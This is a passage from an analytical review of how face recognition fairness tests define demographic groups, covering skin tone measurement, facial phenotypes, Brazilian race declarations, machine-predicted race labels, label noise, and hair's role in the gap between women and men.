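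*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) argues that racial categories change over time and may not capture the range of faces in a population. *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021) adds that race is sensitive information, so labelling people in a public dataset by race may breach their privacy or expose a threatened group to profiling. It also objects that few researchers explain how they chose their racial categories.

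### Skin reflectance against race in eleven camera systems

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of the idea. This is the study of 363 people and eleven commercial camera systems that ISO/IEC's report summarised. The systems are from 2018, so the results are out of date. One commercial algorithm compared the new photographs with existing ones of the same person. The researchers also measured how much light each face reflected in the person's enrolment photograph.

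They then fitted linear models to the mated scores and to the time each person took. Skin reflectance had the largest effect of any attribute they examined. People with darker skin had lower scores and took longer, and reflectance predicted both outcomes better than self-reported race did. The effect on scores varied between camera systems, although all of them used the same algorithm, and it almost disappeared for the most accurate system. This suggests much of the problem was in the cameras. A tester who reported only a racial gap might have blamed the algorithm instead.

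The difference persisted in some later equipment. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that, at the 2021 rally, the median system identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin, so its miss rate was more than twice as high for people with darker skin. The best systems identified over 98% of every demographic group.

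Cook and colleagues measured only mated scores, so their study did not cover false matches. Howard and colleagues cite research in which skin tone estimated from the photographs did not account for African Americans' higher FMR. Skin tone may therefore explain part of the gap in false non-matches but little of the gap in false matches.

### How measurement error can make race look like the cause

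A comparison between skin tone and race is fair only if the tester measures both well. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, lightness alone determined how well face recognition worked, but a statistical model could still identify race as the cause if the lightness measurements were noisy.

A simple version shows why. Suppose each extra unit of lightness raises a person's mated score by β, and White people in the test are on average D units lighter than Black people. Let r be the share of the variation in measured lightness within each race that is real, the rest being random error. A regression on measured lightness and race then finds:

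- an effect of rβ for each unit of lightness, which is too small
- a racial gap of (1 − r)βD, although race has no effect of its own.

If half the variation in measured reflectance is error, the model attributes half of the gap to race. Reflectance predicted scores better than race in the 2019 study despite measurement error, which strengthens the result. But reflectance measured from a photograph also depends on exposure, so it may have predicted scores partly because it captured image quality.

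Skin tone measured from a photograph can be very inaccurate. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared photographs of eight people taken by three cameras on the same day. On a standard lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), faces from one camera were on average 21.7 units darker than faces from another. When the researchers measured people's skin directly with a colorimeter, a calibrated device held against the skin, almost everyone fell between 30 and 70, so changing the camera could move a face across about half the human range. Sirotin (2022) reports that only about 60% of the images in one public set of arrest photographs had face colours within the natural range for skin.

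Human raters can allow for bad lighting to some extent, but their ratings of skin tone may partly be judgements about race. In the 2024 study, 1,523 people rated the same eight faces on one of two ten-step scales. Their ratings shifted much less between cameras than the images did. However, they rated Black people about two steps darker than White people whose skin was equally light by the colorimeter. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. Eight faces are too few to say how large the effect is in general.

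The Fitzpatrick scale has a related problem. In Howard and colleagues' tests, the type that people reported through the standard medical questionnaire correlated more closely with their race than with their measured skin tone. *Gender Shades* used the same six types and assigned them from photographs. A colorimeter avoids these problems, but the person has to be present, so researchers cannot use it on the millions of existing photographs.

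### Eyelids, noses, lips and hair

Yucer and colleagues labelled people using 21 categories covering skin type, eyelids, nose, lips, hair type and hair colour. They used RFW, the dataset with four racial groups, and the test part of VGGFace2, a collection of photographs from image searches. They tested two networks that are now several years old. One was trained on a racially unbalanced set of photographs, and the other on a set with 7,000 people in each of four racial groups.

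The table gives some of the RFW results. Both people in every non-mated pair came from the same category. The researchers kept only the hardest pairs they found, so accuracy in ordinary use would be higher.

| Accuracy | Unbalanced training | Racially balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Monolid eyes (no visible crease in the lid) | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| Other eyes | 89.9% | 93.8% |
| Wide nose | 90.7% | 91.0% |
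| Narrow nose | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Full lips | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Small lips | 91.9% | 95.0% |
| Skin type 1 (lightest) | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| Skin type 2 | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Skin type 3 | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Skin type 4 | 89.9% | 93.6% |
| Skin type 5 | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| Skin type 6 (darkest) | 93.8% | 94.8% |

The network trained on racially balanced data was more accurate in most categories, but its gap between monolid and other eyes was about 4 points, compared with 1.6 for the other network. Balancing by race evidently does not guarantee equal results by facial feature. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of balancing, because the two networks also differed in size and training method.

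For the network with unbalanced training, the researchers next merged the skin types into three pairs and crossed all the features except hair colour, which gave 43 groups with enough people to test. Eyelids gave the most consistent result. In all 11 comparisons between groups that differed only in their eyelids, accuracy was lower for monolid eyes, by 3 to 15 points. The four largest monolid groups all had straight hair and skin of type 3 or 4, and their accuracy was 3 to 5 points below that of otherwise similar people. Sorting by skin tone alone would have hidden this difference by putting people with and without monolid eyes in the same group.

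The effect of nose shape depended on skin type. Among people with the lightest skin, accuracy was lower for wide noses in all four available comparisons. Among those with the darkest skin, it was higher for wide noses in three out of four. These results contradict Yucer and colleagues' statement that accuracy was always lower for wide noses when the other features were the same. Some of these groups are tiny, though, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

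Skin type itself produced another reversal. In the table, the first network did better with types 5 and 6 than with types 3 and 4. Across the 43 combined groups, it did worst with the darkest skin:

| Skin types | Average accuracy of the combined groups |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 92.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 90.6% |
| 5 and 6 | 87.0% |

How the researchers chose pairs may explain the contradiction. For each single feature, they aimed to draw 20,000 mated pairs and keep the 3,000 least similar. A person with five photographs supplies only ten mated pairs, so a category with fewer than 2,000 people cannot provide 20,000. Types 5 and 6 together had about 2,700 people, so at least one of them must have fallen short. The 3,000 pairs kept for that type would then have included easier ones than those kept for types with a full draw. The error rates fit this explanation. The FNMR was about 4% for types 5 and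 6 and above 8% for types 3 and 4, while type 5 had the highest FMR of any skin type, at 10.3%.

### Whether features reveal more bias than race

Yucer and colleagues conclude that grouping faces by facial features reveals larger differences in accuracy than grouping them by race. They measure bias by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which in their chart is larger for facial features than for RFW's four racial groups or for a division into light and dark skin. However, they took the racial accuracies from an earlier paper instead of calculating them from their own pairs, so part of the difference could come from the choice of photographs.

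The comparison between lighter and darker skin also depends on one small category. The researchers averaged the accuracies for types 1 to 3 and for types 4 to 6, giving each type equal weight. For the network with balanced training, the averages were 93.0% for lighter skin and 94.2% for darker skin. But type 1 had only 602 pairs, compared with 6,000 for the other types. Without type 1, the average for lighter skin rises to 94.8%, which is higher than the average for darker skin.

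Small groups also account for most of the spread in accuracy among the combined groups. The standard deviation is 2.4 points across the 21 single categories and 5.1 points across the 43 combined groups, but the latter falls to about 2.3 points when groups with less than 1% of the people, or roughly 110 at most, are left out. Every group with an accuracy below 89% was that small. The larger spread therefore isn't enough to show that crossing features uncovers much more bias. The software may work badly for some of these rare combinations, but the groups contain too few people to establish which ones.

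The labels are another weakness, because one experienced annotator labelled all 11,654 people in the two datasets, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each. Judging noses or lips differently would have changed who was in some groups, and we can't estimate how much this matters from a single set of labels.

The researchers tested identification on VGGFace2, where the differences were much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Everyone in that test was in the database, so the test could not measure FPIR. Only about eight of the 500 people had type 6 skin.

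### Adding red and yellow to light and dark

Two people can have equally light skin of different hues. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) therefore measures hue as well as lightness. It uses a colour system with one axis from green to red (a) and another from blue to yellow (b). The hue angle is arctan(b/a), and for skin it usually lies between 0° (pure red) and 90° (pure yellow). The paper classes a face as light if its lightness is above 60 and as yellow if its hue angle is above 55°.

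In a set of portraits with self-reported ethnicity, skin lightness alone separated Black from White people but not the other groups. White and Latino people had similar lightness, while most Asian people were on the yellow side of the hue boundary. A dataset that covered the full range from light to dark could therefore still leave out many skin colors.

Thong and colleagues tested three openly available face recognition models on 1,000 pairs of photographs. They published percentages, from which these error counts follow:

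| Wrong decisions | Light and red (387 pairs) | Light and yellow (328) | Dark and red (161) | Dark and yellow (124) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 15 (3.9%) | 17 (5.2%) | 12 (7.5%) | 4 (3.2%) |
| FaceNet | 17 (4.4%) | 22 (6.7%) | 11 (6.8%) | 6 (4.8%) |
| Dlib | 20 (5.2%) | 20 (6.1%) | 9 (5.6%) | 9 (7.3%) |

ArcFace had a higher error rate for dark skin (5.6%) than for light skin (4.5%) when faces were grouped by skin lightness alone. Grouping by hue as well split the dark-skinned group into two, which had the highest and lowest error rates of all the groups.

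These differences are too small to rely on. If four equal groups shared the 1,000 pairs and all had a true error rate of 5%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.8 points. The gaps for FaceNet and Dlib are smaller than that. ArcFace's gap is 4.2 points, but it is based on only 16 errors and is about 1.6 standard errors. The researchers also report that all three models did better with red skin than with yellow skin, but ArcFace's two published totals appear to be swapped, since the counts in the table give error rates of 4.9% for red and 4.6% for yellow.

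The stronger evidence for hue comes from face analysis, and it does not show that hue affects whether software can tell two people apart. Given two faces, Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured light skin over dark and red over yellow, and both differences were statistically significant. In another experiment, the researchers edited photographs to make faces redder. Microsoft's smile detector then wrongly detected smiles more often, and its accuracy on people who were not smiling fell from 81% to 70%.

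One advantage of measuring hue is that it can stay stable when the lighting changes. When Thong and colleagues digitally changed the lighting on one face, its hue barely changed, but its lightness ranged from 59 to 71, so the same person would count as dark in one picture and light in the others. Make-up and coloured light can still change hue a great deal.

### Where to cut a continuous scale

A boundary such as 60 is a convention, and moving it can reverse a result. Suppose a tester divides people into four equal bands, from darkest to lightest, with invented FNMRs of 5%, 1%, 2% and 4%. There are three places to divide them into "dark" and "light":

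| People counted as dark | FNMR, dark | FNMR, light |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest band | 5% | 2.3% |
| Two darkest bands | 3% | 3% |
| Three darkest bands | 2.7% | 4% |

The software appears biased against dark skin, unbiased, or biased against light skin, depending on where the line between dark and light is drawn. This can happen only because the error rate falls and then rises again as skin gets lighter. If it fell steadily, everyone on the dark side of any line would have an error rate at least as high as anyone on the light side. The dark group's average would then always be higher, and moving the line would change only the size of the gap.

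Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, present an algorithm called FairGroups that chooses the cuts from the data. It works as follows:

1. The tester measures everyone's skin tone and decides how many groups to make.
2. The algorithm divides the scale into many narrow intervals and counts the people and the outcomes of interest in each.
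3. From running totals of these counts, it calculates the outcome rate for every possible stretch of neighbouring intervals.
4. It tries every way of joining the intervals into the chosen number of groups and gives each a score.
5. It keeps the partition with the highest score.

The score is Σ wₖ(xₖ − X)², where wₖ is a group's share of the people, xₖ is its outcome rate and X is the overall rate. In the example with four bands, the three possible cuts score 1.33, 0 and 0.33 (with rates in percentage points), so FairGroups would choose the cut with the highest score, which separates the darkest band from the other three.

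The researchers first tested FairGroups on 50,000 synthetic data points. They divided a scale from 0 to 100 into five segments at 20, 30, 55 and 88, and set the chance of a favourable outcome in those segments at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The algorithm recovered the segments almost perfectly. This was a fairly easy test, because the differences between neighbouring segments were large and the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to look for.

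Shilova and colleagues then applied FairGroups to 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a set of celebrity pictures in which annotators labelled some faces "attractive". They chose this label, which they know is biased, to illustrate the method. They trained a classifier to predict it, so this experiment also involves face analysis rather than identity matching. The classifier gave the label less often to women with darker skin. When the women were split at the usual lightness of 60, the rates for both groups were close to the average, and the researchers warn that a tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier was fair. The FairGroups cut showed a clear difference between the groups.

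The usual split still revealed some of the gap. For two groups, the score simplifies to w(1 − w)d², where w is one group's share and d is the difference between their rates. The paper reports variances of 0.045 for the usual split and 0.079 for FairGroups, but these look like standard deviations, the square roots of the scores. A variance of 0.045 would require a gap of at least 42 percentage points, which does not fit two groups close to the average. If the figures are standard deviations, the gaps are at least 9 points with the usual split and 16 with FairGroups, and a careful tester would have noticed either one.

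Adding hue to lightness gave a clearer example. With the usual boundaries, one of the four groups received the label at about the average rate. FairGroups moved the boundaries and found a group in the same corner of the colour range whose rate was about 20 points below average.

### The cost of searching for the worst cut

With 100 intervals and six groups, FairGroups has about 72 million partitions to try, so the best-scoring partition gets part of its score by chance. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this search. Choosing the cuts on one set of people and measuring the gap on another corrects the problem.

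Shilova and colleagues partly did so by applying the cuts from CelebA to a second collection of photographs, FFHQ. For two groups, the spread was 0.097, almost as large as the 0.101 they got by choosing the cut on FFHQ, and well above the 0.071 from the usual cut. FairGroups' advantage is therefore unlikely to be mainly due to chance. But both tests used the same classifier and the same software for estimating skin tone, so an error in either would affect both. The skin tone software is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check its measurements.

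Another drawback of the score is that it favours groups of similar size. A group of 1% of people whose rate is 30 points below everyone else's adds about as much to the score as a 6-point gap between two equal halves. FairGroups can therefore miss a small group with very poor results, as can the rule that Kearns and colleagues proposed.

The method could be adapted to face recognition by using false non-matches as the outcome. False matches would be harder to use, because the algorithm would have to divide pairs of people instead of individuals.

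### Whether race labels are still needed

Grouping by features protects privacy less than it appears to. Yucer and colleagues chose these features because of their link to race, so anyone who knows a person's skin type, eyelid shape and hair type could often guess that person's race. Someone could use a public list of these labels for profiling, much as they could use a list of races.

The law also limits how far features can replace race. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Shilova and colleagues cite, prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, colour and ethnic origin. A gap by skin tone bears directly on colour, but a gap by eyelid shape would matter mainly as evidence about ethnic origin, and someone would have to establish the connection. Skin tone cannot stand in for race either, because people of different races can have the same tone. If software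 worked badly for Indian people and well for Black people with equally dark skin, a test that recorded only tone would average the two. Cook and colleagues could compare race and skin reflectance as explanations in 2019 because they had recorded both for the same people.

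## Self-declared, perceived and predicted race labels

Race labels may come from people's own statements, from observers judging a photograph, or from software that predicts race. Tests that use the same racial categories but different labeling methods can put different people in each group and so measure different error rates.

### A Brazilian test with self-declared labels

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) tested face recognition on videos of elected Brazilian politicians, using the race or colour each politician had declared to the electoral authorities. Brazil has five official categories: white, black, yellow, indigenous and *parda*. English speakers often translate *parda* as "mixed-race", but it refers to appearance and social perception, not ancestry. It was the largest category in the 2022 census, with 45.3% of the population, against 43.5% for white and 10.2% for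 black. The American and European categories in most face datasets have no equivalent of *parda*.

The test has 547,519 face images of 5,103 politicians, from 10,811 video clips. One network compared each image with the official portraits of 70,861 people. Diano and colleagues sorted the images by difficulty, which they measured by how similar each image scored to the same person's portrait:

| Difficulty | Similarity to own portrait | Images | Right person ranked first |
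|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | Between 0.30 and 0.60 | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 0.30 or less | 27,426 | 19.10% |

The network was almost perfect for every group on the easy and medium images. On the hard ones, it did best with white politicians, somewhat worse with black and *parda* politicians, whose results were very similar, and worst with yellow and indigenous politicians. The researchers conclude that gaps between groups widen as images get harder.

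That is true of gaps in percentage points, but the ratio of failure rates may behave differently. At 99% accuracy, two groups could look alike on a chart even if one failed twice as often as the other. On the hard images, the overall failure rate is 81%, so no group can fail more than 1.24 times as often as the average.

The measure of difficulty also hides part of the gap. An image counts as hard if it scores low against the portrait of the same person, which can happen because the picture is blurred or because the software handles that person's face badly. Suppose 4% of one group's images are hard and 10% of another's, and both groups have the table's failure rates at each level of difficulty. Comparing the groups within each level would show no gap, but their overall failure rates would be 3.8% and 8.6%. A tester therefore needs to know what share of each group's images are hard, as well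 as how the software does on them.

Indigenous politicians had some of the worst results in searches of the hard images when everyone was in the database, but the best results in a test where some people were absent. Chance could explain this reversal. If politicians had the same racial mix as the population, only about 30 of the 5,103 would be indigenous. Each politician supplied about 107 images from roughly two clips, so a few people could have a large effect on the result.

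### Without a *parda* category

A tester who used only "Black", "White", "Asian" and "Indian" would have to leave out nearly half of Brazil's population or move them to another group. Many would probably be labelled White. In *Race, resources, and representation* (Bueno and Dunning, 2016), a study of Brazilian politicians, 45% to 61% of them counted as non-white under the census categories, depending on how the researchers settled unclear cases. When the only choices were black and white, the non-white share was 22% to 30%.

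Brazilian electoral rules instead combine *parda* and black people. Ferreira and Bussinguer (2024) explain in *Autodeclaração racial e efetividade da política pública de ação afirmativa* that both qualify for campaign money reserved for *negra* candidates. At census proportions, *parda* people would make up 82% of this merged group and largely determine its error rate. If the FNMR were 8% for black people, 3% for *parda* people and 4% for white people, the merged group's FNMR would be 3.9%. That is slightly lower than the rate for white people, even though the software would fail black people twice as often as white people.

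### Declarations that change

Diano and colleagues prefer official declarations because they contain less labelling noise than annotators' guesses. But these declarations often change. CNN (2021) found that one in four candidates who had run before declared a different race or colour in 2020. According to The Conversation (2021), 16% of the black and *parda* candidates who won in 2020 had declared a different race in 2016.

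New rules in Brazil in 2020 directed more campaign money to black and *parda* (mixed-race) candidates, which gave some politicians a reason to change their declared race. Others told CNN that they or their staff had made a mistake. The Brazilian Report (2022) found changes in the other direction too, with 43 of the 124 lawmakers elected in 2018 as black or mixed-race registering as white when they took office. Testers could therefore put the same person in different groups depending on which official record they used.

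Ferreira and Bussinguer showed a mock panel pictures of members of Congress who had declared themselves black or *parda* in 2022, and the panel often disagreed with the declarations. The disagreement doesn't prove the declarations false. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) treats the race people choose on a form and the race others see in them as separate measures. It suggests that the first suits population statistics and the second suits research on discrimination, because discrimination depends on how others see a person.

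### How far face datasets agree

Most face datasets rely on observers' judgements, and researchers have no common list of categories. A review of 60 papers on race and fairness from 2018 to 2020, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found no evidence that researchers followed shared norms. According to Yucer and colleagues' list of dataset categories, FairFace has a separate category for Middle Eastern people, UTKFace includes them in "Others" and RFW has no category for them.

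Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied whether datasets agree when their categories do match. They took four datasets with Black, White, East Asian and South Asian faces, and trained a classifier on each to predict the labels. They then tested each classifier on all four datasets:

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
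|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on the other datasets than on its own. The drop for the BFW classifier probably exaggerates the disagreement over race. BFW has only 800 people with many photographs each, so the classifier had probably seen other photographs of the people in its own test.

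Khan and Fu measured agreement between the four classifiers with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score κ is 1 when classifiers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For example, if chance agreement is 25% and the classifiers agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.73. Average agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78) and East Asian (0.73), and lower for South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62).

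The researchers suspected that high agreement on Black faces came from a narrow range of faces in the datasets. To test this, they collected photographs of eight ethnic groups:

| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

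The classifiers agreed far more about Gambians than about Ethiopians, perhaps because the datasets contain many African Americans, whose ancestors mostly came from West and Central Africa. The differences are large, though the samples are small. An error rate for "Black" people in one of these datasets may be a poor estimate of the error rate for Ethiopians.

Some of the disagreement could come from the photographs instead of the labels. Khan and Fu tried to rule this out by splitting each dataset into three parts and training a classifier on each part. Classifiers trained on the same dataset generally agreed more than those trained on different datasets, which suggests that each dataset has its own labelling rules. But photographs from one dataset also tend to share a source and style, and the average increase in kappa was only 3% to 9%.

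### Race labels from software

Labelling millions of photographs by hand is slow, so many testers use software to predict race. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, built a system for this that works as follows:

1. A network already trained for face recognition turns each photograph into a feature vector.
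2. A separate classifier learns to sort the vectors into Asian, Black, Indian and White, using 100,000 labelled photographs of about 25,300 people. The network itself does not change.
3. The researchers check the classifier's accuracy, how much its accuracy varies between groups, and whether it gives the same label to different photographs of one person.

The best version for which they recommend a large network made far fewer mistakes than two widely used tools:

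| Wrong ethnicity labels | BFW | RFW | BUPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 17.7% | 17.7% | 25.6% |
| FairFace | 12.1% | 11.9% | 17.7% |
| New system | 5.0% | 4.8% | 7.5% |

It was also more consistent than FairFace. On a scale from 0 (every photograph of a person gets the same label) to 1 (the labels are evenly spread), it scored 0.08 on BFW, while FairFace scored 0.19. Groups based on skin colour were less consistent than the ethnic groups from any of these three tools.

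"Wrong" here means different from the dataset's label, which may differ from how the person would describe their own race. The new system learned from BUPT's labels, and BUPT and RFW draw on the same collection of celebrity photographs. The system may do less well on a dataset with different labelling rules.

### What label errors do to a gap

Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues derive a formula for the error rate a tester will measure when some labels are wrong. If πₐ is the true share of people in group a, cₐg is the chance that the software gives them label g, and pₐ is their true error rate, then

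measured rate for label g = Σₐ πₐcₐgpₐ / Σₐ πₐcₐg.

The error rate measured for a predicted race label is the average for everyone given that label, including people the software mislabeled. If two equal groups have true error rates of 2% and 6%, and the software swaps 10% of the labels in each direction, the measured rates are 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4% and 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 2% = 5.6%. The mislabeling therefore shrinks the measured gap from 4 percentage points to 3.2.

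The distortion is greater for minorities. If the group with the 6% rate makes up a tenth of the people, half of those labeled as members of it belong to the majority. The minority's measured rate falls to 4%, while the majority's is about 2.05%, so the gap shrinks by about half.

A tester who knows how often the software confuses the groups can correct the measured gap. In the example with equal groups, dividing the gap by 0.8 restores the true 4 points but also makes the standard error 25% larger.

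The formula assumes that, within each true group, people with wrong labels are no more or less likely to suffer a recognition error than the rest. That is doubtful, because both kinds of software work from the same face. The next table keeps the groups equal, the true rates at 2% and 6%, and the swaps at 10%, but changes who gets the wrong label:

| People with the wrong label | Their error rates | Measured rates | Gap in points |
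|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of their true group | 2% and 6% | 2.4% and 5.6% | 3.2 |
| Those with poor photographs | 10% and 30% | 4.0% and 4.0% | 0 |
| Those who resemble the other group | 6% and 2% | 1.6% and 6.4% | 4.8 |

A blurred photograph can cause both a wrong race label and a false non-match. In the second row, half of each group's recognition errors are counted under the other group's label, so the gap disappears. If more than half were, the gap would reverse.

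In the third row, the recognition software's error rate for each person matches that of the group they resemble. The people given each label are then the ones whose error rates fit it, which exaggerates the gap between groups. The usual assumption that noisy labels make a system look fairer can therefore be wrong.

Wrong labels can also distort the false match rate (FMR), which is measured on pairs of people, either of whom can be mislabelled. Suppose the FMR is 0.001 within each of two equal groups and 0.0001 between them. If 10% of labels are swapped, 18% of the pairs labelled as one group actually contain a person from each, and the measured FMR falls to 0.00084. A group whose members are often mislabelled can therefore seem to have a lower FMR than it does.

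### Whether to use racial categories

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, question whether work on fairness should rely on racial categories. Designers who ignore race risk reproducing racial inequality, they argue, while those who use racial categories risk treating a product of law, politics and segregation as a natural property of each person. They propose that an algorithm instead look for segregated groups, using information such as where people live, their appearance, social class and ancestry. Designers could then aim for equal results across those groups.

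Hanna and colleagues share the concern but reject replacing race with race-like groups. They argue that this does not address the problem, because race still affects people's lives. Groups that describe housing segregation may also be of little use for studying courts or employment. People may still interpret the new groups as races, as many do with the results of genetic ancestry tests.

The point about context applies strongly to face recognition, because people in the same segregated district don't necessarily have similar faces. Clusters of similar faces would suit the technology better, but an error rate for "cluster 7" would be hard to use in a complaint of racial discrimination. NIST often uses country of birth, which cannot distinguish between black, white and *parda* Brazilians.

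The best reason to keep racial categories in tests is that they can reveal harm to people whom others already treat as a group. Without ethnicity labels, the National Physical Laboratory could not have found that the British police software produced far more false positives for Black women than for White women. Such a test needs labels only for its volunteers, so it does less to entrench racial categories than a product that assigns a race to everyone it scans.

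Hanna and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their categories and, where possible, collect more than one measure of race. Benthall and Haynes advise recording who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances. The dispute over COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, shows the need for such records. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS using race labels from a Florida sheriff's office, but one of its journalists told Hanna and colleagues that they did not know how the office had assigned the labels.

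## Hair, image quality and other non-demographic groups

Even perfect labels for race, sex and age would leave out other things that differ between groups, such as beards, long hair, make-up and lighting. A tester can also sort images by these and see how much of a demographic gap remains. Researchers have done this most often for the gap between women and men. In most tests women have more false matches, and often more false non-matches. Hair seems to account for much of both gaps, but the evidence is stronger for some groups than for others.

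### Smiles, head angle and make-up

Albiero, K.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested several suspected causes one at a time. They ran ArcFace, an openly available network, on arrest photographs from a collection called MORPH, on portraits from the University of Notre Dame and on web photographs of Asian people. For each sex they measured how far mated scores stood apart from non-mated scores, using a statistic called d-prime:

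d′ = (difference between the two averages) / √(average of the two variances).

A higher value means better separation and so fewer errors. The table shows how far women's d-prime fell below men's.

| Photographs kept | Black people, MORPH | White people, MORPH | Notre Dame | Asian people, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.62 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Neutral expression | 1.53 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
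| Head nearly level | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Forehead uncovered | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.46 | Not tested |
| Women without make-up | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

No filter closed the gap. Leaving out photographs of women wearing make-up narrowed it by 22% to 37%, but also made photographs of different women score as more similar to each other.

D-prime combines both kinds of error and does not show the effect of using the same threshold for every group. In the arrest and university photographs, a threshold that gave men a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 gave women a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

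### Equal amounts of visible face

Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, looked at how much of the face each picture shows. Women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, and women's faces are smaller on average, so less of the standard cropped image shows skin and features. The researchers evened this out as follows:

1. Software labelled every pixel in each photograph as face or not face.
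2. The researchers masked, in everyone's photographs, the areas that showed face in fewer than 10% of the women's.
3. For each woman's photograph, they picked the man's photograph whose visible face area overlapped most with hers.
4. They compared the scores of the selected women and men.

Before the change, women's mated scores were lower than men's in all three sets of photographs, by a d-prime of 0.20 for White people in MORPH, 0.31 for Black people in MORPH and 0.09 at Notre Dame. Afterwards, women's scores were the same as men's or slightly higher. The gap in false non-matches disappeared, but women still had more false matches.

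Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, added a commercial algorithm and a web collection of Asian celebrities. With equal face area, women's FNMR in the arrest photographs again became equal to or slightly lower than men's. Among the celebrities, women's FNMR stayed higher, but the gap shrank, and it shrank further when the researchers also balanced make-up. The 2021 paper says equal face area "mitigates" women's disadvantage in false non-matches, whereas the earlier paper had concluded that it "reverses" the disadvantage.

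### Beards and false matches

Albiero and Bowyer suggested that women have more false matches because women's faces naturally vary less. They counted how many eigenfaces, patterns that add up to a picture of a face, were needed to reproduce 95% of the variation between people. In MORPH, the count was 187 for White women and 222 for White men, and 229 for Black women and 287 for Black men. In the Notre Dame images, however, the count was slightly higher for women than for men. The comparison also included men's beards, so some of the extra variation among men may have come from beards rather than face shape.

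Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, tested whether hair helps explain the gap between women and men. They removed photographs of bald people and people with facial hair, then paired each remaining photograph of a woman with one of a man in which hair covered nearly the same area. They used ArcFace and a second network trained on equal numbers of women and men. They measured the gap with d-prime, the distance between women's scores and men's, where zero means no gap.

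| Network and photographs | Non-mated scores, before | After | Mated scores, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, White people, MORPH | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| ArcFace, Black people, MORPH | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| ArcFace, White people, the researchers' own set | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |
| Balanced training, White people, MORPH | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
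| Balanced training, Black people, MORPH | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Balanced training, White people, own set | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

A 75% fall in d-prime is not the same as a 75% fall in the false match gap, although Bhatta and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose non-mated scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, and the threshold gives men an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The ArcFace figures for Black people then imply that women had 6.6 times as many false matches as men before the balancing and 1.7 times after it. For White people in MORPH, the ratio would fall only from 2.6 to 2.0.

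The balanced sets kept only about 2% of the White men's photographs in MORPH and 4% of the Black men's. To check whether chance explained the results, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. With ArcFace, the balanced result for false matches among Black people was about 20 standard deviations below the average for the random subsets, too large a gap to be due to chance.

The results for mated scores are much weaker. Among White people in MORPH, the random subsets had an average d-prime of 0.402, nearly twice the gap in the full collection, because small samples add chance differences. The balanced subset's d-prime of 0.004 was only 1.6 standard deviations below that average. Bhatta and colleagues took anything beyond one standard deviation as strong evidence, but about one result in three falls that far from the average by chance. At least 360 of the 522 remaining White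 men had only one photograph, and so no mated pair. Albiero and Bowyer's larger samples provide better evidence that visible face area matters for false non-matches.

In a check of 100 clean-shaven men of each race, the software that detected beards correctly classified 81 of the White men but only 32 of the Black men. The balanced set therefore left out most clean-shaven Black men, and those who remained may not have been typical.

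The beard explanation fits the formula for pairs. Facial hair divides men into subgroups that look less like each other, which lowers the FMR for men as a whole. But a split into bearded and clean-shaven would not be enough to explain the lower FMR. The software labelled 90% of the Black men's photographs as having facial hair, so about 82% of random pairs had the same label. Differences between beards probably matter as well.

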